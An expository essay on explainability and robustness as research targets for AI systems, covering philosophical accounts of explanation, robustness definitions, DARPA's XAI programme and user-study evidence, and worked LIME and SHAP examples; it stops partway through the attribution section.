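# Explainability and Robustness as Research Targets for AI Systems

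## What explainability and robustness mean, and what makes them research targets

Funders, lawmakers and laboratories want artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be explainable and robust. Loosely, a system is explainable if people can get an adequate account of what it does and why. It is robust if it keeps working when conditions change or when somebody tries to make it fail. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has run a programme on each property, and the European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties concerning both. Both terms are so broad that two groups can each report a more robust or more explainable system after measuring almost unrelated quantities.

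### Trained models

Nearly all the systems discussed here contain a trained model, which is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The model takes an input, such as the pixel values of an X-ray, and computes an output, such as a probability of pneumonia. Developers collect examples with the right answers attached, and a training algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the parameters little by little until the outputs come close to those answers. A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, can have billions of parameters.

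Such a model is hard to understand even though its developers can inspect every number in it, because nobody assigned meanings to its parameters and a single output depends on a great many of them at once. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) consider printing all the parameters and intermediate values. They conclude that for anything beyond a trivial problem, nobody could understand the printout or make practical use of it.

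It is also hard to predict what the model will do on unfamiliar inputs. Developers hold back some of their examples as test data, and the error rate on these is a good estimate of the error rate in use, provided that the new data resemble the old. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, collect cases where they did not. In one, a model for diagnosing pneumonia scored well partly because it relied on hooks visible at the edges of the X-ray images. Training favours any pattern that predicts the answer in the examples, whether or not the developers had it in mind. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, mentions an image classifier that uses grass to predict "cow", a shortcut that fails when the cow is not on grass. A difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use is called distribution shift.

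A model that predicted patients' risk of dying from pneumonia shows both difficulties. Caruana and colleagues described the model, and Lipton (2016) retells the case in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. The model gave patients with asthma a lower risk. That pattern was in the data because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and more of them had survived. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would have received less of the treatment that had been saving them.

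### What counts as an explanation

A doctor might ask why a model rates an asthmatic patient as low-risk. Philosophers have several accounts of what a good answer would be, and AI researchers have borrowed from most of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* dates the modern debate from the deductive-nomological model, whose most influential statement is Carl Hempel's. On this model, we explain an event by deriving it from premises that include at least one law of nature. For example, we can explain why a pipe burst by citing the law that water expands when it freezes and the facts that the pipe was full and sealed and the temperature fell below zero. Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* adds two types of explanation that rest on statistical laws. The well-known problem with the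 deductive-nomological model is that some derivations explain nothing. One can derive the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow is not why the flagpole is that tall. The problem is worse for neural networks, because one can always derive the output exactly from the parameters, the input and the rules of arithmetic. Such a derivation is like the printout in Sheh and Monteath's example, from which the doctor would learn nothing.

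James Woodward's 2003 account bases explanation on causes instead of derivations. An explanation names something that, if an intervention had changed it, would have made the outcome different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* give a rough version for single events, in which one event explains another if both happened, the second would not have happened without the first, and the first gives the second some chance of happening on other occasions too. Trained models suit this account unusually well because the experiment takes very little effort. A researcher can change the patient's entry for asthma from yes to no, leave everything else alone, and run the model again. If the estimated risk goes up, the asthma entry was a cause of the low estimate. Many practical methods use comparisons like this to produce feature attributions, which are scores for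 how much each input contributed to one output.

However, the answer is about the model, not pneumonia. Asthma did lower the estimate, but it doesn't protect patients. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) points out that "explanation" in this field means an understanding of how a model works rather than how the world works, and finds the term misleading partly for that reason.

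In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) complained that most researchers in the field relied on their own intuition of what a good explanation is, and turned to philosophy, psychology and the study of conversation to find out how people actually explain things. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. A doctor may ask why an AI system's estimate is low for one patient when it is high for another of the same age and with the same fever. A good answer cites what differs between the two patients and leaves out what they share. People also select one or two causes from a long chain, and they explain to a particular listener. Miller's lecture slides present the exchange as a dialogue in which the listener can accept an explanation, ask for more, or argue back. A doctor deciding whether to believe the estimate and an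 engineer looking for the fault in the training data may ask the same question, but they need different answers.

Fitting an explanation to its listener can make it less accurate. Sheh and Monteath accept that when a service robot has puzzled its owner, an explanation the owner will believe may work better than a true one, while an accident investigator needs the true one. The investigator needs faithfulness, which means agreement between an explanation and what the model actually computes. Lipton warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people may, deliberately or not, produce plausible falsehoods. He compares this to admissions officers who credit "leadership" for decisions that were in fact based on race or gender. Miller's findings don't guard against this because they describe which explanations people accept.

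*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions and merges them into one that makes the dependence on audience and purpose explicit. It defines an explanation as a piece of information that contributes to somebody's understanding, with four elements to specify: the audience (a representative member of some target group), the subject, the context and the goal. In the paper's running example, Bob orders a coffee from a smart coffee machine, nothing comes, and he gives up. An app on his phone later tells him that the machine was still being cleaned. The audience is consumers, the subject is the failed order, and the goal might be Bob's trust in the machine. A maintenance worker would need different information about the same event. The system that gives the explanation (here, the app) can be separate from the system being explained (the machine).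 When they are the same, Leue and colleagues call the system self-explainable.

Leue and colleagues chose "contributes to" carefully. One of the earlier definitions required information that makes any representative of the group understand, so one confused consumer would be enough to show that something was not an explanation. Later in the same paper, they tighten their wording to require that the information be provably correct and its contribution to understanding measurable. This seems attainable for a coffee machine with a complete engineering specification, but doubtful for a neural network. They want explanations that follow deductively from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings, yet they admit that a model of the surroundings is always an idealisation. The only exact description of a trained network is normally the network itself, which nobody can read. The case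 for the stricter wording also rests on two invented traffic scenarios. The stricter wording makes more sense as an ambition than as a test of what counts as an explanation. For most purposes, it is enough to define an explanation as information that helps a particular audience understand something about an AI system for a particular purpose.

### Explainability, interpretability and the case against both words

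A system has explainability when somebody can give adequate explanations of it. Many writers use "interpretability" for the same thing; Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a review of 100 studies with users, note that the two words and "transparency" often stand in for one another. But "interpretability" also has two narrower uses. It can mean that a model is simple enough to read, like a short list of rules or a small decision tree; that is Rudin's sense, and Rudin wants such models for high-stakes decisions. Or it can mean research on the internal workings of a large network, which nobody would call simple. A readable model is one route to explainability. The common alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which somebody produces after training for a model that people cannot read directly. (Leue and colleagues use "post-hoc"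 differently, for an explanation that arrives after the event.)

Lipton objects that even "simple enough to read" covers several properties. A model might be transparent because a person could work through the whole calculation from the input and parameters in reasonable time, because each input and parameter has an intuitive meaning, or because mathematicians can prove that the training procedure always settles on one solution. A model can have one of these properties without the others. A linear model, which adds up its inputs with a weight on each, does well on the training procedure, but no person can work through one with ten thousand inputs, and the weights lose their intuitive meaning when the inputs are elaborately engineered. Even a small linear model can mislead, since the weight that ties vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes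 old age or immune deficiency. Lipton therefore argues that a claim about interpretability has to fix a definition first, and that anyone offering post-hoc explanations should state an objective and show evidence of meeting it.

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that if terms like "interpretability" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, nobody can judge whether a technical feature captures them. Interpretability is also often only a means to something else, such as justified decisions or decisions free of discrimination, so making it the goal confuses one possible solution with the problem. Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the article, published under the same title, repeats its comparison to asking a person why they gave an answer and hearing how their neurons are firing. That report might be accurate in every detail without justifying the answer.

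Krishnan's advice works where people can state their goal in advance. If the worry is that a hiring model rejects qualified women, an auditor can compare rejection rates directly and needs no explanation of the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, say explanation is needed when the developers' statement of the problem leaves out something important that nobody can specify in advance, which they call incompleteness. They say postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance rightly run without explanations, because errors do little harm or because the system has been studied long enough to be trusted. With the pneumonia model, by contrast, test scores did not reveal the problem and hardly anyone would have thought to write a test about asthma, but a doctor who saw asthma lowering the estimate would have noticed at once. Krishnan,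 as Pedeferri reports, does not claim a decisive case for abandoning the concepts, so the disagreement is smaller than the title suggests, and on either view people who ask for explainability should say what they want it for.

### Robustness as a relation with four places

"Robustness" is also ill-defined, according to *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022), which summarised 380 papers. The general definition it reports is that a model's performance should not suffer much from errors in its parameters. This definition leaves out inputs, yet the two main branches of research the paper describes, on deliberate attacks and on natural disturbances, both concern altered inputs.

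Freiesleben and Grote propose that robustness is never a property of one thing alone. A full statement of it has four parts: what must stay stable, what varies, over what range it varies, and how much change is tolerable. They also write it as a formula. Let T be the thing that must stay stable, M the thing that varies, D the range, α the tolerance, and d a measure of distance between two values of T. Then T is robust if

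for every m in D: d(T, T given do(M = m)) ≤ α

The "do" means that somebody intervenes to set M to the value m. This is again Woodward's notion of cause, and it connects explainability and robustness more closely than their separate literatures suggest. An explanation of Woodward's kind identifies a change that would have altered the output, while a robustness claim covers a range of changes that would alter it little or not at all.

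Because the formula must hold for every value of M in the range, one bad value is enough to break robustness, however rarely it occurs. Freiesleben and Grote use this to distinguish robustness from estimates of uncertainty, which give unlikely conditions less weight. The range therefore also needs limits, since every model fails under some conditions. The tolerance depends on the use. A model that supports clinical decisions has to vary much less than one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

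A pedestrian detector, which finds people in a driving system's camera images, is an example of how much depends on the slots. The figures below are invented.

| | Fog | Hostile sticker | New city |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must stay stable | Share of pedestrians found within 40 metres | The same | The same |
| What varies | Density of the fog | A printed pattern on a coat or lamp post | The place the images come from |
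| Over what range | Visibility from 50 metres up to clear air | Any pattern up to 20 centimetres square | Twelve named cities absent from the training data |
| Tolerable loss | 5 percentage points at any density | 10 points with the worst pattern | 3 points in any of the cities |

The top row is the same in all three cases, but the targets are different. Fog varies along a single scale and involves no opponent, and engineers can test every step from thin to thick. The sticker comes from an opponent who searches for the worst pattern, so the range means little until someone specifies what that opponent knows, wants and can change. This specification is called a threat model, and an input deliberately altered to make a model err is called an adversarial example. Freiesleben and Grote cite work in which a coloured patch placed in the scene disabled the motion-tracking component of self-driving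 cars. The new city is a distribution shift that doesn't vary along a single scale. Streets, clothing, light and traffic all change at once, and even the right answer may change if the local rules count a person on a scooter as a pedestrian. Engineers should not expect success on one target to carry over to the others. Training the detector on foggy images gives no particular reason to think it will withstand the sticker, and according to Freiesleben and Grote, even the common defences against deliberate attack tend to work only for certain attacks.

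A classifier can be stable and still be wrong. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, postulate that a classifier that gives the same answer to every input is as robust as a classifier can be. Fog never changes the answer of a detector that always reports an empty road, even when there is something on the road. Their framework connects robustness to accuracy through an inequality. If a classifier is right on a share α of ordinary inputs (α is now an accuracy, not a tolerance), and a disturbance changes the correct answer with probability at most ε and the classifier's answer with probability δ, then its accuracy on disturbed inputs is at least α − ε − δ. For example, if a classifier is 95 per cent accurate in clear air, and fog changes the correct answer in 1 per cent of images and the classifier's answer in 4 per cent, its accuracy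 in fog is at least 90 per cent. The guarantee is weak if accuracy on ordinary inputs is low. Freiesleben and Grote similarly argue that if a model does poorly even on data like its training data, it has more serious problems than a lack of robustness.

### From a word to a research target

Filling the slots gives a definition. A research target is a goal stated precisely enough that people can judge progress towards it, so it also needs a measure, a baseline and a threshold. For the detector in fog, the measure might be the number of pedestrians it misses on real foggy roads, or in clear images with computer-generated fog added. One baseline is the same detector in clear air. Another is an ordinary detector in the same fog, which is needed to tell whether a new training method helped. The threshold is the 5 points, and it should be set before the results come in. Without a threshold, any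 improvement counts as progress, and researchers have no way to say that a method failed.

Robustness to the sticker is harder to measure because nobody can try every pattern. Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs a model still gets right under attack within a given threat model. Tibo and colleagues insist that a particular attack's success rate only approximates robustness. The error can only make the detector look safer than it is, because a weak attack misses bad patterns. To narrow the gap, researchers can use an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, or seek certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change within the range alters the output or violates some stated property.

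Explanations are hard to evaluate because researchers need to measure a person's understanding, which lies outside the machine. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation by how much of the real situation each one keeps.

In application-grounded evaluation, the most demanding level Doshi-Velez and Kim describe, real users do the real task. If the explanations are for doctors, doctors make diagnoses with them, and researchers check whether the doctors catch more errors. A system that gives homework hints has to raise later test scores. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend a baseline that is hard to match, which is how much explanations written by humans help other people with the same task. These studies are slow and expensive, and experts have little time for them, but a good result is direct evidence of success.

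Human-grounded evaluation still uses human subjects but simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can take part. Researchers might show volunteers two explanations and ask which is better. They might also show an explanation and an input, then ask what the model will output or what would have to change in the input to get a different answer. Choosing the better explanation records a preference, so Lipton's warning about plausible falsehoods applies in full. Predicting the model's output is a more demanding and informative test because the volunteer has to match what the model does, including its mistakes.

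Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers compute a formal property as a stand-in for quality, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of inputs an explanation mentions. This costs little and turns explainability into an optimisation problem that computer scientists know how to solve. Doshi-Velez and Kim require that somebody has already shown, with human subjects, that the stand-in tracks what people understand. How to choose good stand-ins was an open question when they wrote. They suggested building a large table of real tasks against explanation methods, recording the measured benefit to users in each cell, and looking for patterns that would predict which method suits a new task. They conceded that this would be expensive, since every cell needs an experiment in a real application.

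## DARPA's Explainable AI programme: explanations judged by their users

DARPA was already planning to fund experiments with users when Doshi-Velez and Kim were weighing the cost of such experiments. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) invited research teams to build AI systems whose explanations would enable end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the systems. The call for proposals defines an end user as someone who depends on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions. For example, an intelligence analyst needs to know why software recommended an activity for investigation, and a test operator who watches a new autonomous system in trials has to decide how to use it on later missions. The programme started in May 2017 and ran for four years.

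### What DARPA asked for

Early AI systems reasoned in logical steps over more or less readable symbols, and they could show users a trace of those steps. Machine learning systems work better but leave no readable trace. DARPA believed that the most accurate models tend to be the hardest to explain. It wanted to give developers a range of techniques to choose from, and it sketched three strategies.

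"Deep explanation" keeps the neural network but modifies it or adds to it. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha describe a Raytheon BBN system that answers questions about images and video. Its developers matched units inside the network to concepts such as wheels, so it could report that an object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars. The "interpretable models" strategy replaces the ordinary network with something more structured, such as a list of rules. "Model induction" leaves the original model unchanged and treats it as a black box. Researchers feed it many inputs, watch the outputs, and build a simpler model that approximates its behaviour. A team at Charles River Analytics also experimented on trained models by systematically including and removing concepts, then building a causal model of their effects, an approach close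 to Woodward's idea of an explanation.

Among other techniques, DARPA's call suggested training a second network to write explanations, much as other networks caption pictures, and using story generation to "rationalize" a system's reasoning plausibly. Either technique could clearly produce unfaithful explanations, which satisfy the analyst but have little to do with the computation behind the recommendation. The programme had no measurement category for faithfulness, although a user who has learned from an unfaithful explanation should do badly at predicting what the system will do.

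DARPA set two problem areas, one for each kind of user. In data analysis, a model classifies events in video, images and other records, and the analyst has to reject false alarms and notice when the model has gone out of date. In autonomy, a simulated vehicle or other agent learns by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and the operator decides which tasks to give it. Eleven teams built systems. A twelfth, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, worked on the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator. For the first 18 months, the teams tested their systems on problems of their own choosing. DARPA planned to spend the remaining 30 months comparing the systems on common problems.

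The evaluation was to follow seven steps:

1. The evaluator gives the developers training data or a simulator and describes the tasks that users might face in the final test.
2. The developers train an explainable model, and the evaluator may record how many hours of human work this takes.
3. The developers join the model to their explanation interface.
4. Users work on the tasks while the system makes decisions and explains them.
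5. The decisions and explanations help or hinder the users.
6. The evaluator measures the model's accuracy and how far the explanations helped users understand and manage the system.
7. The evaluator takes the same measurements for existing machine learning techniques with a basic interface, as a baseline.

This baseline alone cannot show that explanations work, because a more accurate model could also make users do better with the new system. The plan that Gunning and Aha describe therefore uses four conditions: the new system with full explanations, with partial ones and with none, plus a state-of-the-art system that cannot produce explanations. Comparing the first three isolates the effect of the explanations. Comparing the new system without explanations to the state-of-the-art system shows whether the developers gave up accuracy to make the model explainable.

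### Five measures that can disagree

DARPA called the measurement of explanation effectiveness a research challenge in its own right. It proposed five kinds of measure.

| Measure | What the evaluator records |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Users' ratings of how clear and useful the explanations are |
| Mental model | Whether users understand single decisions, know the system's strengths and weaknesses, and can predict what it will do |
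| Task performance | Whether users make better decisions |
| Appropriate trust | Whether users know when to rely on the system and when not to |
| Correctability | Whether users can identify and correct the system's errors |

The psychology team arranged most of these in a chain of hypotheses, any of which can fail. The team proposed that a good explanation satisfies users and improves their mental model of the system, that a better mental model improves their performance, and that the whole process leads them to trust the system appropriately.

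Satisfaction takes the least effort to measure and is the easiest to achieve without the others. Asking users to predict the system's output is a stricter test, but it is still a substitute for the real task. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied these two ways of evaluating explanations in two online experiments and a think-aloud study, and concluded that both can mislead.

A good mental model doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Turek's 2021 DARPA briefing on the programme, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, describes work by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare on software that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in medical images. An algorithm selected example images as explanations, to teach radiologists how the software decides. The radiologists then predicted the software's answer better than they predicted the condition itself. This is a success by the mental-model measure, but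 radiologists also need to know whether the software's answer is right.

Task performance and trust can also diverge. Suppose an analyst answers yes or no about each of 100 videos, using software that is right about 90 of them (the numbers are invented). An analyst who accepts every answer scores 90 without understanding anything. Now suppose that explanations lead the analyst to overrule the software 13 times, correcting 5 of its 10 errors but also rejecting 8 correct answers. The score falls to 87. Whether the explanations helped depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false correction.

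*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) repeats a definition from earlier work on which trust in an AI system is warranted only if the system is actually trustworthy. On that definition, an explanation that makes people trust an untrustworthy system does harm. Correctability requires access to the model, which no explanation provides. An analyst may know that the software confuses vans with trucks but be unable to retrain it. DARPA thought correctability was beyond most machine learning techniques of the time and counted it as extra credit.

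### What the programme found

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, according to Turek. Researchers supervised about 1,900 of them, in person or by video call, and the rest took part alone, many on online platforms. The clearest finding was that users prefer a system that explains its decisions to one that gives decisions alone. Explanations improved users' performance only if the task was hard enough for help to matter, and they were more helpful when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. The effort of reading explanations could also make users do worse, and results could change over time. Turek reports these as general lessons without effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how large the benefits were.

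Several of the successes that Turek reports with numbers or comparisons are not about end users. A technique from the University of California, Berkeley used an explanation algorithm to check whether an image classifier was looking at the right evidence, and corrected the classifier's first guess if it was not. Accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on birds, from 86.9 to 88.3 on dogs and from 87.5 to 88.9 on aircraft, without anyone reading the explanations. At Carnegie Mellon University, people with an explanation tool were better than the automated detectors of September 2020 working alone at detecting classifiers that an attacker had secretly tampered with. In other Berkeley work, a self-driving system accepted written advice from its users, which raised their trust much more than explanations alone did. Turek adds that the advice made the car safer, and without that the rise in trust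 would be weak evidence of success.

The team at Oregon State University published a more detailed account, which includes some disappointing results. *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) summarises several studies in which people who knew strategy games, but had no training in AI, tried to work out how an AI player made its decisions. The first study had 124 participants in four groups. One group saw no explanations. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that the AI attended to. A third saw bars showing the rewards that the AI expected from each possible move, and the fourth saw both the maps and the bars. Participants predicted each of 14 decisions before seeing it, and at the end wrote down how they thought the AI worked.

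Two tests of the user's mental model gave different results for the same people. Only the group with both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with none. For predictions, the reward bars helped more than the saliency maps, but accuracy rose and fell from one decision to the next in every group, and nobody seemed to improve with practice.

Dodge and colleagues suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of an AI that lacked a coherent model of its own world. They built a new player that predicts how the game will unfold and searches through possible moves, and they showed users its search tree. In a small comparison with 11 people per group, those who saw the tree made 48 statements about the AI's reasoning that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 from those whose explanations included no look-ahead. But participants also had to invent a method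 for using what they saw, so the team gave them one adapted from the US Army's after-action review. Users say what they expect to happen, watch what happens, describe why it happened, and write down what they have learned before moving on.

In the final experiment, people looked for ten known flaws in the AI's reasoning. Those who followed the review procedure filed 13.2 problem reports on average, against 6.3 for those who did not. They also found more of the ten flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct. This is the most encouraging of the programme's results for which detailed figures have been published, and it concerns the job DARPA had in mind for the test operator. Both groups had the same explanations, so the experiment shows that a good procedure makes explanations more useful, but it does not show how the procedure would have done without any. Dodge and colleagues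 came to think of explanation as a kind of teaching, in which the exercises matter as much as the material.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

The best-controlled evidence from outside the programme comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's weights, and therefore the model itself, so an unfaithful explanation could not be the cause of a poor result.

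The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or all eight of an apartment's features, with its workings either shown or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the model's predictions were identical in all four groups, so the groups with a model differed only in how it was presented. Participants practised on ten apartments and were then tested on twelve. For each test apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two test apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high.

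People who could see how the two-feature model worked were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people with the opaque eight-feature model followed theirs, even though people's own estimates were less accurate than the model's. People who could see a model's workings were also less likely to correct its mistakes on the two odd apartments.

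The later experiments suggest that transparency was a disadvantage because people who were busy reading the model's workings overlooked the odd apartments. The second experiment used lower prices, closer to those in the rest of the country, and gave similar results. In the third, participants made an estimate before they saw the model, and those with a transparent model corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a short text told some participants that the apartments were odd, and the disadvantage of transparency almost disappeared. The participants were lay people with little at stake, and professionals might read more carefully.

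These results seem to conflict with Turek's lesson that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. The tasks and explanations differed, so both may be true. The Oregon State procedure and the third apartment experiment both made people commit to their own view before they saw the machine's output. Neither team tested that step in isolation, but it might help more than many refinements to the explanations.

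Explanations have not always helped professionals. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) reports a study with the financial company Feedzai, in which fraud analysts judged real past transactions already known to be fraudulent or legitimate. None of the three popular feature-attribution tools tested (LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter) improved the analysts' decisions compared with showing them the model's prediction alone. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, this was an application-grounded evaluation.

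A single study's result can be due to chance, and some studies have found clear benefits from explanations. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people chose between options and researchers counted correct answers. People given an AI's prediction and an explanation scored 0.52 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores spread out) higher than people with no help (95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). They scored 0.09 standard deviations higher than people given the prediction without an explanation (0.01 to 0.16). If accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the explanations would add about one correct answer in a hundred.

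Even that estimate may be too high. Haag graded the studies for risk of bias, based on factors such as how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they might have reported results selectively. In the studies with a low risk, explanations added 0.05 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The figure was 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The advantage over working without AI shows no such pattern, so the benefit of the AI's predictions seems reliable, but it is doubtful that explaining them adds to it.

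The kind of explanation made little difference. Feature attributions added 0.11 standard deviations, similar examples added 0.07, and counterfactuals, which describe a change to the input that would alter the output, had an effect of −0.02. These differences could easily be due to chance. Haag suspects that an explanation helps when its form suits the task, and cites a study of medical images in which explanations of why the model gave its answer were associated with less mental effort and better performance than more elaborate kinds. That is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not measure how well explanations suited tasks. It also left out numerical estimates, like the apartment prices, and outcomes other than accuracy, such as speed or long-term learning.

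### A field that mostly builds methods

DARPA specified a user, a task and a baseline, which most research on explanations does not do, according to Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They examined 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences (ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR) in 2023 and 2024. About 77 per cent proposed a new method. Only 11 per cent formally defined what the explanations were meant to achieve, and 11 per cent included a study with users, while 56 per cent tested faithfulness.

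A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each paper and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about it. When Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of its answers by hand, they agreed with 22. An error rate of about one in eight could shift a figure like 11 per cent considerably, but hardly enough to close the gap with 77 per cent. The researchers also point out that user studies are more common at human-computer interaction conferences, which they did not include. The figures therefore describe machine learning research, not all work on explanations.

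In their second survey, 34 researchers and practitioners answered questions about a recent project. They could give several reasons for wanting explanations. Twenty wanted to increase trust, twenty to understand patterns in data, and eighteen to debug a model, while only three mentioned complying with regulations. Feature attribution was the most popular approach, used by 24 respondents across 16 techniques. Eighteen had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and ten because rigorous research supported it. Only four had run a user study, while eight had either not checked faithfulness or assumed it. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

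Still, 15 of the 34 said that explanations had helped significantly, and another 11 said they had helped moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more willing to answer, and that earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Satisfaction is thus a problematic measure even among experts. The respondents' favourable opinion is weak evidence, and it doesn't contradict the trials, because many of them were debugging models or exploring data, which Haag's meta-analysis doesn't cover.

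Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field has worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before deciding what they are for. They want papers to define a precise objective, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness, name a real use, and evaluate the explanations in that use with the people concerned. They would still allow automatic scores that have been shown to predict how well people do on a particular task. Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked for much the same in 2017. Stumpf, Teso and Daly report in *Explainability in Focus* that a 2025 seminar of specialists was still calling for standard metrics and reusable experiments. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research on models' inner workings if its main purpose is scientific understanding.

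Some researchers think that existing methods are too flawed to build foundations on and should be dropped in favour of new ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that by foundations they mean clear goals and tests, which new methods would need too. Others object that quick, informal methods give practitioners something useful now, while theory takes years. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that shared principles save more effort in the long run, which is a reasonable expectation, but they don't demonstrate it.

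The most serious objection is that explainability might develop as deep learning did, with engineers finding methods that work long before anyone can say why. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a measurable sign of progress, increasingly accurate predictions, and that research on explanations has no equivalent. This is convincing as a description of current practice, but an equivalent is available for at least one purpose. All of Haag's 33 studies measured whether people with explanations made more correct decisions than a control group. Only about one in nine of the 617 papers ran a user study of any kind, so few could have measured this.

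## A credit decision: contribution scores, counterfactuals and readable models

In this invented example, a lender refuses a loan and the applicant asks why. The lender's model takes two facts about the applicant, an income of £40,000 and debts of £18,000, and computes a score from 0 to 100. The applicant scores 35, and the lender approves applications that score at least 40. The lender could give a number for how much each fact contributed to the score, describe a change that would have led to approval, or, if the model is simple enough, show the applicant the model itself. These replies have different uses, and some are much easier than others to check against the model.

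### Contribution scores

One of the best-known feature attribution methods is LIME, which comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016). It works on any model because it only has to run the model, not look inside it. The idea is that even a very complicated function may be nearly straight over a short enough distance, so a simple model can imitate it near one applicant. The method has five steps:

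1. Describe the input in terms that a person can understand. For a loan these might be income and debt, for a text the presence or absence of each word, and for an image patches of similar pixels.
2. Create a large number of variations by changing or removing some of these components at random.
3. Run the original model on every variation and record the outputs.
4. Give each variation a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real input.
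5. Fit a simple linear model to the weighted results, using only a handful of features. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In the last step, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where the sum runs over the variations z, f is the lender's model and π(z) is the weight from step 4. With 5,000 variations, a laptop could explain one output of a model made of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds.

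Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. The program classified 94 per cent of the test posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

The method has two weaknesses. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the applicant, no linear model will approximate it well; Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit and reporting it to the user. The variations are also random, so a second run can give different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

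SHAP, the main alternative, has a firmer mathematical basis. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed it from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and the score with no information. Suppose that the scores are as follows:

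| Information supplied | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Income only | 60 |
| Debt only | 30 |
| Income and debt | 35 |

If income comes first, it raises the score from 50 to 60, a contribution of +10. If it comes after debt, it raises the score from 30 to 35, a contribution of +5. Income's Shapley value is the average over both orders, +7.5. Debt contributes −20 if it comes first and −25 if it comes second, which averages −22.5. The two values sum to −15, the change from 50 to 35.

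The general formula for the contribution of feature i, out of n features, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the score when only those features are available. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, each fraction is one half. With 23 features there are more than eight million sets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

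Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the contributions add up to the output, a missing feature contributes nothing, and if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination of features, that feature's contribution doesn't fall. LIME with its usual weights can violate the first or third property, but a different choice of weights in its regression produces Shapley values.

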